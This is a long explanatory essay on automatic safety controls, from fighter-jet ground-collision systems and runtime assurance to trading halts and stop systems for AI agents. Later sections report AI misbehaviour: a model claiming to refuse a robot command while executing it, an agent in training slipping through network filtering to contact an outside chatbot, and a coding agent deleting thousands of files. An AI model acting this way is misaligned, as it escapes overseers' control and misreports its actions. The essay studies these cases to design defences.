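This explains the order of the design requirements, which the same paper gives as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the detailed rules. To avoid doing harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when equipment it depends on has failed. To avoid interfering, it must not act during landings,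 when a healthy aircraft is meant to descend to the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off. Auto GCAS will therefore let some crashes happen. For example, an aircraft that is too slow to recover gets a speed warning but no automatic pull-up.

Lockheed Martin says that nearly three decades of research went into the system. Flight tests on an F-16 began in 2009, and by autumn 2010 testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The system entered service in late 2014. Outsiders can check only some of this work, though. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that no known unclassified study set out a complete framework for such a system.

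The ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, gave that count when announcing that Israel would install the system (NEWSru.co.il, 2026, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*). The count may be out of date, because the same figures appear on the company's website in a text that still describes 2020 as the future, and by 2022 the US Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved.

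Some of these saves involve judgement, since nobody can know what a distracted pilot would have done in the last second. The trainee who blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre in Arizona is a clearer case. The system began rolling the aircraft upright, and the trainee came round during the recovery and pulled harder. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. A count of saves can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

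The US Navy's experience suggests that warnings alone are not enough. The system on its F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters warns pilots that they are about to hit the ground and tells them how to avoid it, but can't take control, according to The Aviationist. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy said that an automatic system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the past two decades. It now plans to install one, Aviation Week reported.

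The Navy's older Hornets are getting ATAWS, a system that first gives visual and audible warnings, pulls up only if the pilot doesn't respond, and hands back control at a safe altitude (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). Pilots flew 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, 16 of them mainly to check whether it would act when it shouldn't. They found only minor anomalies, and the Navy planned to start installing it in the fleet in 2026.

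### Why full automation has worked here

Few machines have a job as well defined as these:

| | Reactor trip | Compressor shutdown | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Overheating of the core | Overheating of the compressor | Flying into the ground |
| Trigger | A reading such as pressure or neutron level crosses its limit | Temperature crosses its limit | The room left for a recovery is almost gone |
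| Response | Drop the rods | Stop the compressor | Level the wings and pull up |
| Testing | Regular tests of channels and rods | Regular tests of sensor and shutdown | Test flights, then years of service |

The measurable trigger makes the system much easier to test, because engineers can write down when the machine should act, create those conditions on purpose and see whether it does. With only one hazard to test for, the trials can closely resemble what the machine will meet in service. That makes 1,670 successful pull-ups good evidence that the next one will succeed, and much stronger evidence than the same number of successes spread over a thousand different tasks.

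The case is also stronger because the response is nearly always right and a false alarm usually does little harm. An unnecessary reactor trip loses the company some electricity sales, and an unnecessary pull-up spoils a training exercise (in combat it could be worse, which is one reason for the rule against interfering). Engineers can therefore decide in advance what the machine should do when the readings are doubtful. This approach is much less useful where every response might cause serious harm.

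### The objection from general-purpose machines

A general-purpose machine, such as an AI agent that runs a company's accounts and correspondence, has few of these advantages. It could pay the wrong supplier, send a confidential file to a customer or delete records a court has asked for. It has no gauge to show when an email is a mistake. Holding back a payment is usually safe, but it could breach a contract or leave someone unpaid. A long record of good behaviour is also less reassuring, because the developer may replace the underlying model next month.

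Alves and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to machine learning. They suggest that engineers often use it mainly because they can't write the desired behaviour down as explainable logic. That makes it hard to state formal requirements to test against, and changes in the outside world can alter the behaviour in ways that nobody intended. The developers of Auto GCAS could say in advance what a correct pull-up was. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so its success is weak evidence for letting a learned system act alone. Driverless cars do use machine learning, but their crash records cover a far wider range of situations and are harder to interpret.

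Protection engineers can accept most of this and reply that a general-purpose machine rarely needs all its abilities when it has only a second to act. A car can choose its route slowly, while a separate and much simpler function handles emergency braking. An accounting agent can hold an unusual payment until a person has looked at it. If thieves are using a stolen password to empty an account, a machine has to act at once, but it only has to freeze the account, and the bank can unfreeze it later.

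Auto GCAS gives this reply some support, because the pilot is the complicated and unpredictable part of the F-16. The system's engineers built a simple check that works whatever the pilot is thinking, without first proving that the pilot's judgement was correct. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a study using an F-16 test jet, says that the same principle can supervise complex flight controllers whose safety is difficult to verify. If so, engineers could replace the pilot with a program and keep the check.

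But a system with a simple response may still need a complex trigger. Auto GCAS can look up the height of the ground on a stored map because terrain is fixed. A car's emergency braking is as narrow a response as the F-16's, but deciding when to brake depends on recognising almost anything that might appear on a road. The car has to distinguish a child from a plastic bag, at night and in the rain, which generally requires machine learning. Keeping the response narrow limits what the car can do when it is wrong, but doesn't make its recognition more accurate.

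## The case for limits set in advance and enforced by a fast automatic check

A learned system that drives a car or runs a company's accounts is too complex to test the way engineers tested Auto GCAS, but it may still be possible to keep it within limits. People decide beforehand what the system must never do, and a mechanism simple enough to test thoroughly intervenes whenever the system is about to do it. Otherwise, the system acts without waiting for human approval.

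Engineers have taken this idea furthest in vehicles and aircraft, where they call it runtime assurance. A simple, trusted monitor checks a complex controller and replaces its commands before the system crosses a safety limit. Software developers are now trying something similar with AI agents, but this is harder because an agent's limits concern money, files and messages, and the laws of motion can't predict when the agent will cross them.

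### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper and a later slogan about using "simplicity to control complexity". In Simplex, a complex controller does the job, and it can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. A safety controller can perform only one or two verified manoeuvres, such as braking to a halt. A decision module chooses which controller is in command.

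The decision module must act before the machine reaches a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the safety controller can keep the machine within the constraint set. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller before the machine leaves the safe set.

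*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to decide when the safety controller should take over. At each step, the decision module computes which states the system could reach if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the safety controller then took over. If any of those states breaks a limit, the safety controller takes over immediately. Otherwise the complex controller runs for another interval, and the module repeats the test.

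This test doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so a developer can replace the neural network without repeating the safety proof, provided that the brakes and the physics stay the same. This partly answers the objection that a general-purpose machine's record means little once its model changes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* still advises having some confidence in the complex controller, and if that controller were bad, the backup would presumably be in control much of the time.

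The safety controller doesn't always need to be proved safe in advance either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with each other, even though some of the networks' commands were unsafe.

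But the safety controller needs a safe state it can reach. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its safe state might be flying in a circle that engineers know is clear.

### How early the backup must take over

Take a drone flying at 10 metres per second towards the edge of restricted airspace. From the moment it reaches the switching point, 0.3 seconds pass before it starts to slow down, which covers the interval between checks, the computing and the response of the motors. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. By the same stopping-distance formula as for the car, it needs

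$$10 \times 0.3 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 \text{ metres}$$

So the safety controller must take over at least 15.5 metres from the boundary. The complex controller can carry on with 16 metres left, but if the safety controller takes over with only 15 metres left, the drone will enter the restricted airspace however well the safety controller works.

The distance the drone needs grows quickly with speed, from 4.6 metres at 5 metres per second to 56 metres at 20 metres per second. A monitor that always switched at 56 metres would be safe up to 20 metres per second, but it would keep a slow drone out of airspace the drone could use safely. A better monitor recalculates the distance as the speed changes.

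The result depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 19.7 metres to stop, and one that switched at 15.5 metres would stop about 4 metres past the boundary. Designers add a margin for this, which further reduces the usable airspace. They also have to decide when the complex controller gets command back. If it regains command the moment the drone is safe, it may fly the drone straight back toward the boundary, and the two controllers can swap command several times a second.

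*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes tests of a related design. A small drone flying at more than 100 km/h stopped short of a virtual fence. In September 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School helped try the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 tests over five flights. Pilots tried to climb above 22,700 feet, descend below 18,700 feet, fly through a virtual fence and pull more than 4 g.

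Instead of switching abruptly, this system blends the pilot's command with a backup command, here for a level 180-degree turn:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and inside the fence throughout. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the system began to intervene further above the floor than necessary. A human pilot flew in every test, so the results show that the limits held against somebody trying to break them. That is a demanding test, but it doesn't cover everything a learned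 controller might do.

### A standard for aircraft

ASTM, a standards organisation, published its first standard for runtime assurance in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to showing in advance that a complex function works correctly. A manufacturer could use a car component or a machine-learning autopilot that would never pass aviation's usual tests by certifying the monitor, switch and backup instead. It could also update the autopilot later with less re-approval.

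Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain that the trusted parts must still meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. They must also cover everything the complex function does, so each condition in which it operates needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer has to build it or forbid flight in that condition.

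This coverage rule is demanding because each hazard needs its own measurement, its own limit and a response that works. A monitor that measures only position and speed would keep the drone out of restricted airspace, but would do nothing about a failing battery or an approaching helicopter. ASTM notes that the approach won't suit every use.

### Why a language model makes a poor monitor

Some limits are easier to state in words than in code, so designers might want a language model to enforce them. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, September 2026) tested whether four models could enforce even simple limits. The models handled written commands for a humanoid robot, with simulated sensor readings, over 40 sessions of 100 commands. The rules included stopping if the camera disconnected, keeping to 30 per cent of full speed when a person was within a metre,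 and not moving when a person was within half a metre.

With the full conversation history in use, the models took this long to deal with a command:

| Model | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |
| qwen3:8b, on a local computer | 1.26 s | 1.66 s |

The benchmark allowed half a second for the robot to stop after losing its camera, and a certified protective stop reacts within milliseconds. The three cloud models were roughly an order of magnitude too slow for the half-second window. The local model was only about two and a half times too slow, though Bajrami and colleagues describe even the fastest model as an order of magnitude too slow. These are small models that newer ones have overtaken, and better hardware might bring one under half a second. Matching the protective stop would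 take a far larger improvement.

If the monitor had GPT-4o-mini's median delay, the drone would travel 44 metres before it began to brake, so the switching distance would rise from 15.5 metres to 56.5. One response in 20 would take at least 13 seconds, and allowing for that would raise the switching distance to more than 140 metres.

The quickest model, qwen3:8b, was also the least reliable. It broke the rules 156 times in its five sessions with full history, while Gemini never did. In one logged exchange, GPT-4o-mini replied that it was rejecting a command but ordered the movement anyway, at 50 per cent speed with a person 0.6 metres away. In an early run, Gemini issued the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its response, which left the robot unresponsive.

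Bajrami and colleagues conclude that time-critical limits should be enforced by deterministic monitors on board the robot, which always give the same output for the same input. They would have language models make only the decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation. The latencies alone are enough to support this conclusion.

### An envelope for software agents

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the idea to programs that build, defend and test software. Some of this work can't wait for approval, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data. Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person defines in advance which actions the machine may take at speed, and within what bounds. Actions inside the envelope run immediately, and people audit them afterwards. The machine may not take any other action without approval, even an urgent one.

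Ghanem's examples show how much the bounds matter:

| Action | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Block a suspicious source of traffic | The machine | The block expires automatically |
| Cut off a live server | The machine | Automatic restoration exists and people have tested it; otherwise a person approves |
| Attack a copy of the system to find weaknesses | The machine | The copy has no route to outside networks |
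| Attack the live system | A person, for each target | There is a time limit and somebody can halt it |
| Change the envelope | The accountable owner | Always |

Ghanem sorts actions by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether an independent check exists, whether an attacker could influence the machine's inputs, and how urgent the decision is. Urgency is the time available divided by the time a competent person needs for a review. If a data theft will finish in 30 seconds and a review takes 10 minutes, the ratio is 0.05, and a person can't approve a response in time.

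The proposal has no experiment to support it, and each organisation has to set its own thresholds. Ghanem also hypothesises that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample of the actions within a well-drawn envelope will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Approval fatigue makes this plausible, but the hypothesis still needs a direct test.

An automatic check can be fast enough. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a prototype that stands between an agent and its tools and decides whether each action can go ahead. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 per cent took less than 9.61 milliseconds. One worker process handled 7,800 actions a minute, while a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each can manage three. Each permitted action gets a signed permit that works for that action only, and the tools will not run without one. When Fatmi made the check time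 out or switched it off, the prototype denied or postponed all 200 test actions. These results come from one developer's workstation, and a busy company network would probably be slower, but the delay could grow considerably before it mattered to an email or a payment.

### The gap between checking and acting

A check can give the right answer and the action can still break the rule, because something may change between the two. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, starts from a definition. Whether an action is admissible depends on the state of the system as well as the action:

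$$\text{Adm}(s, a) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

Here $a$ is the action and $s$ is the state when the action takes effect. Whether "Pay £800" is admissible therefore depends on how much is in the account at that moment.

One of Fernandez's examples involves a shared account. For illustration, the account holds £1,000 and the rule forbids overdrafts.

1. An agent asks to transfer £800. The check finds £1,000 in the account and allows the transfer.
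2. Before the transfer runs, another program uses £500 from the account to repay a loan.
3. The transfer runs on the strength of the earlier permission, and the account is £300 overdrawn.

A more sophisticated rule wouldn't have prevented this, because the existing rule gave the correct answer for the balance at the time. A second check just before the transfer would have shortened the gap, but the balance could still have changed between that check and the transfer.

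Fernandez proves that a system that checks and acts in separate steps can't guarantee that all its actions are admissible if other programs can change the state in between. The result follows mostly from its assumptions, since the overdraft example is already a counterexample if a harmful change can arrive between the check and the action. Programmers have known the basic problem for decades as "time of check to time of use".

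The solution is to make the check and the action one indivisible step. The bank's software can lock the account, read the balance, make the transfer and then release the lock, so the loan repayment can't happen between the check and the transfer. If the repayment comes first, the balance is £500 and the check blocks the transfer. If the transfer comes first, only £200 is left and the repayment fails.

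The gap matters more when conflicting changes arrive more often. If they arrive at random about once a minute, one will fall within a 10-millisecond gap in roughly one of every 6,000 transfers. That is tolerable for a small business, but an agent making 60,000 transfers a day would have about ten such conflicts daily. If nothing else can change the account, the gap is harmless, as Fernandez accepts.

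Human approval makes the gap much longer. If a manager takes ten minutes to approve the transfer, a conflicting change is almost certain at that rate. Fernandez's main addition to the older problem is that passing a decision to a supervisor doesn't remove the gap, so the system must check again when the approval arrives, in the same step as the action. Liu's approval gate would also need this second check, because a permission that was right when the reviewer gave it could be wrong by the time the gate opens.

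The drone has a gap too, since 0.3 seconds pass before it begins to brake. This is safe because the drone can travel only 3 metres in that time, and the switching distance includes those 3 metres. An account balance can drop to zero in a single step, so no margin smaller than the whole balance would be safe, which is why software needs locks rather than a buffer.

Locks work best when one system holds both the information and the action. An agent that checks a manager's calendar and then books a non-refundable flight can't lock the calendar and the airline's database together. Faramesh's indivisible step protects the record of each decision. In Fatmi's test with a million duplicate requests, no action ran twice. Preventing duplicates is useful, but it doesn't stop the calendar from changing while the airline processes the booking.

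*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) places the check at the commit point. The design issues a single-use permission for one exact action and checks current conditions again when the agent uses it. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. The trials covered one type of money transfer in a small prototype.

### What the check cannot see

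A monitor compares measurements with limits, so it fails when the measurements are wrong. Of the 61 rule violations by cloud models in the robot benchmark, three happened because the simulated sensor placed the person further away than they were. A perfectly programmed monitor with no margin for error would have made the same mistakes from the same readings. The VISTA software's model of the aircraft ignored wind. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly.

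Faulty perception is the main difficulty for the braking car. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design from control to perception. It builds on the idea that different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely to share a fault than copies of the same one. That should help, but a dark, rainy road could still cause both to fail at once.

Someone also has to write the rule. "Stay half a metre from people" is easy to program if the robot can measure distance. Bajrami and colleagues contrast it with "do not hand the tool blade-first", which depends on what the object is and how the person will grasp it. Rules like the second are the best reason to use a language model, but the models in the benchmark were slow and sometimes got the simple rules wrong.

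Even a rule that is easy to program may be the wrong rule. Ghanem argues that no automatic check can detect this, because every check takes its specification as given. In one experiment Ghanem cites, coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions' shared failures were concentrated where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Adding more checkers wouldn't have helped much if they all worked from the same text. Ghanem therefore wants a person to own the specification and answer for it.

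The hardest limitation to remove is that a correct rule can permit an action nobody wanted. For example, a manager might tell an agent to email a salary review to Alex, and the agent might pick the wrong one of two people called Alex in the department. Faramesh reduces every request to a standard form that includes the tool, the recipient and the text, but nothing that shows which Alex the manager meant. The check approves the email within milliseconds because the rules allow the agent to email either of them.

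Fatmi deliberately designs the check not to interpret intentions. It has to give the same answer whenever the action, the rules and the state are the same, so that an investigator can replay a decision later and confirm it. Fatmi argues that interpreting intentions would remove that guarantee. This is a reasonable choice for a security mechanism, but it means the check can establish only that somebody allowed this kind of action.

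Wu and colleagues go further by comparing the final action with a structured record of the request. If the record names Alex Kim, the check will stop an email to Alex Khan. But somebody has to turn the manager's words into that record, and if the agent does it, it can write down the wrong Alex. Wu and colleagues accept that their check can't establish whether the record matches what the person meant.

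### Smaller permissions

Supporters of preset limits reply that a check doesn't have to recognise a wrong intention if the agent's permissions restrict how far it can act on one. Under this principle, which programmers call least authority, a program gets only the access its current task needs, often with an expiry date. If the agent can pay only existing suppliers, at most five times a day and £200 each time, a misunderstanding can misdirect no more than £1,000 a day. That limit holds whatever the agent gets wrong, just as the drone's switching distance holds whatever its neural network does.

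The reply works best for harms that add up gradually, as financial losses do. Limiting the agent to one email gives little protection, because a single email can reveal a confidential salary. Restricting it to a named address would be better, but then the manager has to choose the address, which was part of the job they wanted the agent to do.

Tighter permissions also send more legitimate work to people for approval, which brings back the overload that the envelope was supposed to prevent. The natural response is to widen the envelope a little at a time. Ghanem wants the organisation to record each widening as a decision by a named person, so that somebody has to justify it.

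Ghanem requires that the organisation be able to reverse any action within the envelope in a time it can tolerate, which is a stricter condition than a cap on size. A £200 payment to the wrong supplier usually meets this condition because the supplier can send the money back. The email to the wrong Alex does not, because the organisation cannot undo the disclosure of the figure.

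## The case for slowing actions down and keeping them reversible

The email to the wrong Alex passed every check because no rule forbade it. People who want machines to act slowly and reversibly expect some errors like this to get past any check, human or automated. They try to limit how many wrong actions a machine can complete before somebody notices, and to make sure people can undo them.

### How much goes wrong before anyone stops it

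If a machine keeps repeating a mistake, the number of wrong actions it completes is

$$N = r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where $r$ is the number of wrong actions per second and $t_{\text{stop}}$ covers both giving the command and waiting for it to take effect. The timing condition shows whether a person can prevent the harm at all. This formula shows how much harm accumulates when they can't.

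Suppose an agent sends a wrong invoice every two seconds. Somebody notices after 10 minutes, takes 5 minutes to work out what is happening and 1 minute to shut the agent down. By then it has sent 480 wrong invoices. A faster off switch would prevent at most 30 of them, while noticing the problem in 1 minute instead of 10 would prevent 270.

Halving the rate would seem to halve the damage, but that depends on how people find out. If the company notices only when a certain number of customers, $K$, have received wrong invoices, a slower agent takes longer to reach that number, and the formula becomes

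$$N = K + r \times (t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

When $K$ is 300, halving the rate leaves 390 wrong invoices, not 240. Slowing a machine down therefore works much better alongside a check that doesn't depend on complaints, such as comparing a sample of invoices with the orders every few minutes.

### The Flash Crash

Financial markets provide the best evidence for this view, because programs have traded there at high speed for years and exchanges record the time of every trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already lost more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

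An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, valued them at over $4 billion in the statement *Crash Cart* and said sellers were already having difficulty finding buyers. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the firm had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

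The program's rule relied on heavy trading meaning plenty of buyers. But high-speed trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If the firms' reselling doubled the volume, it would sell 3,600. The rate $r$ therefore rose as the market got worse.

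The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., according to a summary of the findings in the trade publication FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). The safeguard is designed to prevent a rapid series of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. When trading resumed, more buyers came forward and the price began to recover.

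The five-second pause gave people almost no time to investigate, so the episode is better evidence for interrupting a feedback loop than for human judgement. The pause also didn't remove the original cause, since the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. It applied only to the futures, and a second collapse began in individual shares at about 2:45. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

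That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price at or before 2:40. Later that month the SEC chairman said the exchanges had cancelled trades in 286 securities. According to the final findings, the total was more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

Cancelling trades undid much of the damage but still hurt some traders. If a share had stood at $40, the exchanges would cancel a sale at $15 but let one at $17 stand, leaving that seller with a loss of $23 a share. Someone who had bought at $15 and resold at $30 would have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and would then owe a share they no longer had.

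### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a US broker, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million because a faulty program ran for 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could then keep sending orders indefinitely.

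In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the scheme's orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

Knight could have caught the error before it did any harm. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

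Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the program. The positions were in an account that also held trades from other sources, which made it hard to tell where the positions came from. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians tried to repair the program while it was still connected to the market.

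In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and Power Peg started running on those too. Restoring an earlier version of a program is a common way to undo a bad change, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The program left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Growing at their average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic block at that point could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

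Knight could reverse the trades in a narrow sense, by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. But the cost left the firm short of capital, and its parent company combined with another trading firm the following July. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### Limits, bands, halts and kill switches

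The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that keep orders from reaching the market if the orders exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an obviously wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, before the failure, so the rule helped only if somebody tested whether the controls worked.

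US markets now combine these limits with other controls:

| Control | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker's system rejects an order that would break a preset limit | Wrong orders that stay within the limit |
| Price band | The exchange refuses trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5 per cent for large companies | Wrong trades at ordinary prices |
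| Trading halt | Trading in a share stops for at least five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds; the whole market stops for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, unless it is nearly closing time | Errors that don't move prices much |
| Kill switch | A broker or exchange cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones | Trades the firm has already made |

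If a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the last five minutes, the exchange will normally allow trades only between $47.50 and $52.50. This price band prevents sales at one cent and leaves far fewer trades to cancel. Price bands would have given much less protection against Knight's error, because the SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 5 per cent in only 75 of the 154 stocks. A functioning capital limit would have protected against the error regardless of price moves.

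The controls also affect different parts of the formula. A pre-trade limit caps the damage even if nobody is watching. A halt reduces $r$ to zero while people work out what is wrong, but it also blocks investors who urgently need to sell, and some may rush to sell before it starts. A kill switch shortens only the time to stop. Knight's staff would still have needed to know when to use one, and the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

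### Stopping an AI model in 35 seconds

Developers of AI models have begun to build similar controls, partly because their staff have been slow to stop incidents. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

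In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping training jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job itself. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

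If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until Control Room is working again. For the same reason, a nuclear reactor's control rods drop when the power fails. A fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, but this is tolerable because research can usually wait. OpenAI's public services run on a separate system with their own shutdown arrangements.

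If staff had been able to stop the September run 35 seconds after acknowledging the alert, it would have ended less than 16 minutes after the first question instead of about 162. Detection and acknowledgement would have taken nearly all of that time, so making the stop instantaneous would save little more. OpenAI has also tried to shorten those earlier steps. It now trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

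Thirty-five seconds is much too slow for some other errors. In an unrelated case that month, a developer said in a since-deleted Reddit post that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, about 466 files a second, a stop that took 35 seconds after somebody noticed and decided to intervene would have allowed about 16,300 more deletions, and a one-second stop would have allowed 466. Cutting off the model's output might not have helped if the agent had already started a command that could delete the files without further output from the model.

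### Making mistakes cheap to undo

When an action can't be stopped in time, designers can slow it down or make it easier to reverse. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends delaying only the steps where a mistake would be serious, a division much like Ghanem's envelope. It warns that a system that checks every step becomes a single point of failure, because all the agent's work queues up whenever the check slows down.

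Delayed deletion makes an irreversible action reversible. When the agent deletes a file, the system hides it and erases it only after, say, 30 days. The waiting period has to be longer than it takes somebody to notice the loss, so 30 days won't save a tax record that nobody opens until the following year. A company that deletes 100 gigabytes a day also has to store three terabytes of unwanted files. If some of them contain personal data that the company has promised to erase, the delay creates a privacy risk. The agent must not have permission to erase the hidden files itself, or it could destroy them before the waiting period ends.

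Separate backups protect against an agent that damages files as well as one that deletes them. They need to be in an account the agent can't reach, or the same mistake could destroy both the originals and the copies. Recovery in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments depended on what the system had saved beforehand, which shows why the timing of the copies matters. With a nightly backup, a company can lose up to a day's work. Restoring can also be slow, since copying back 10 terabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. A company that has never practised restoring may not discover that its backup is incomplete until it needs it.

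A rate limit reduces $r$ directly. If the developer's agent had been able to delete only 10 files a second, it would have deleted about 1,030 in those 103 seconds. But a legitimate job of 48,000 deletions would then take 80 minutes, so people will want exceptions for planned work. The limit should also cover all of an organisation's agents together. Fifty agents each deleting 10 files a second would together delete 500 a second, slightly faster than in the reported case. Knight made a similar mistake by setting limits for some trading groups without linking the firm's total exposure to an automatic block.

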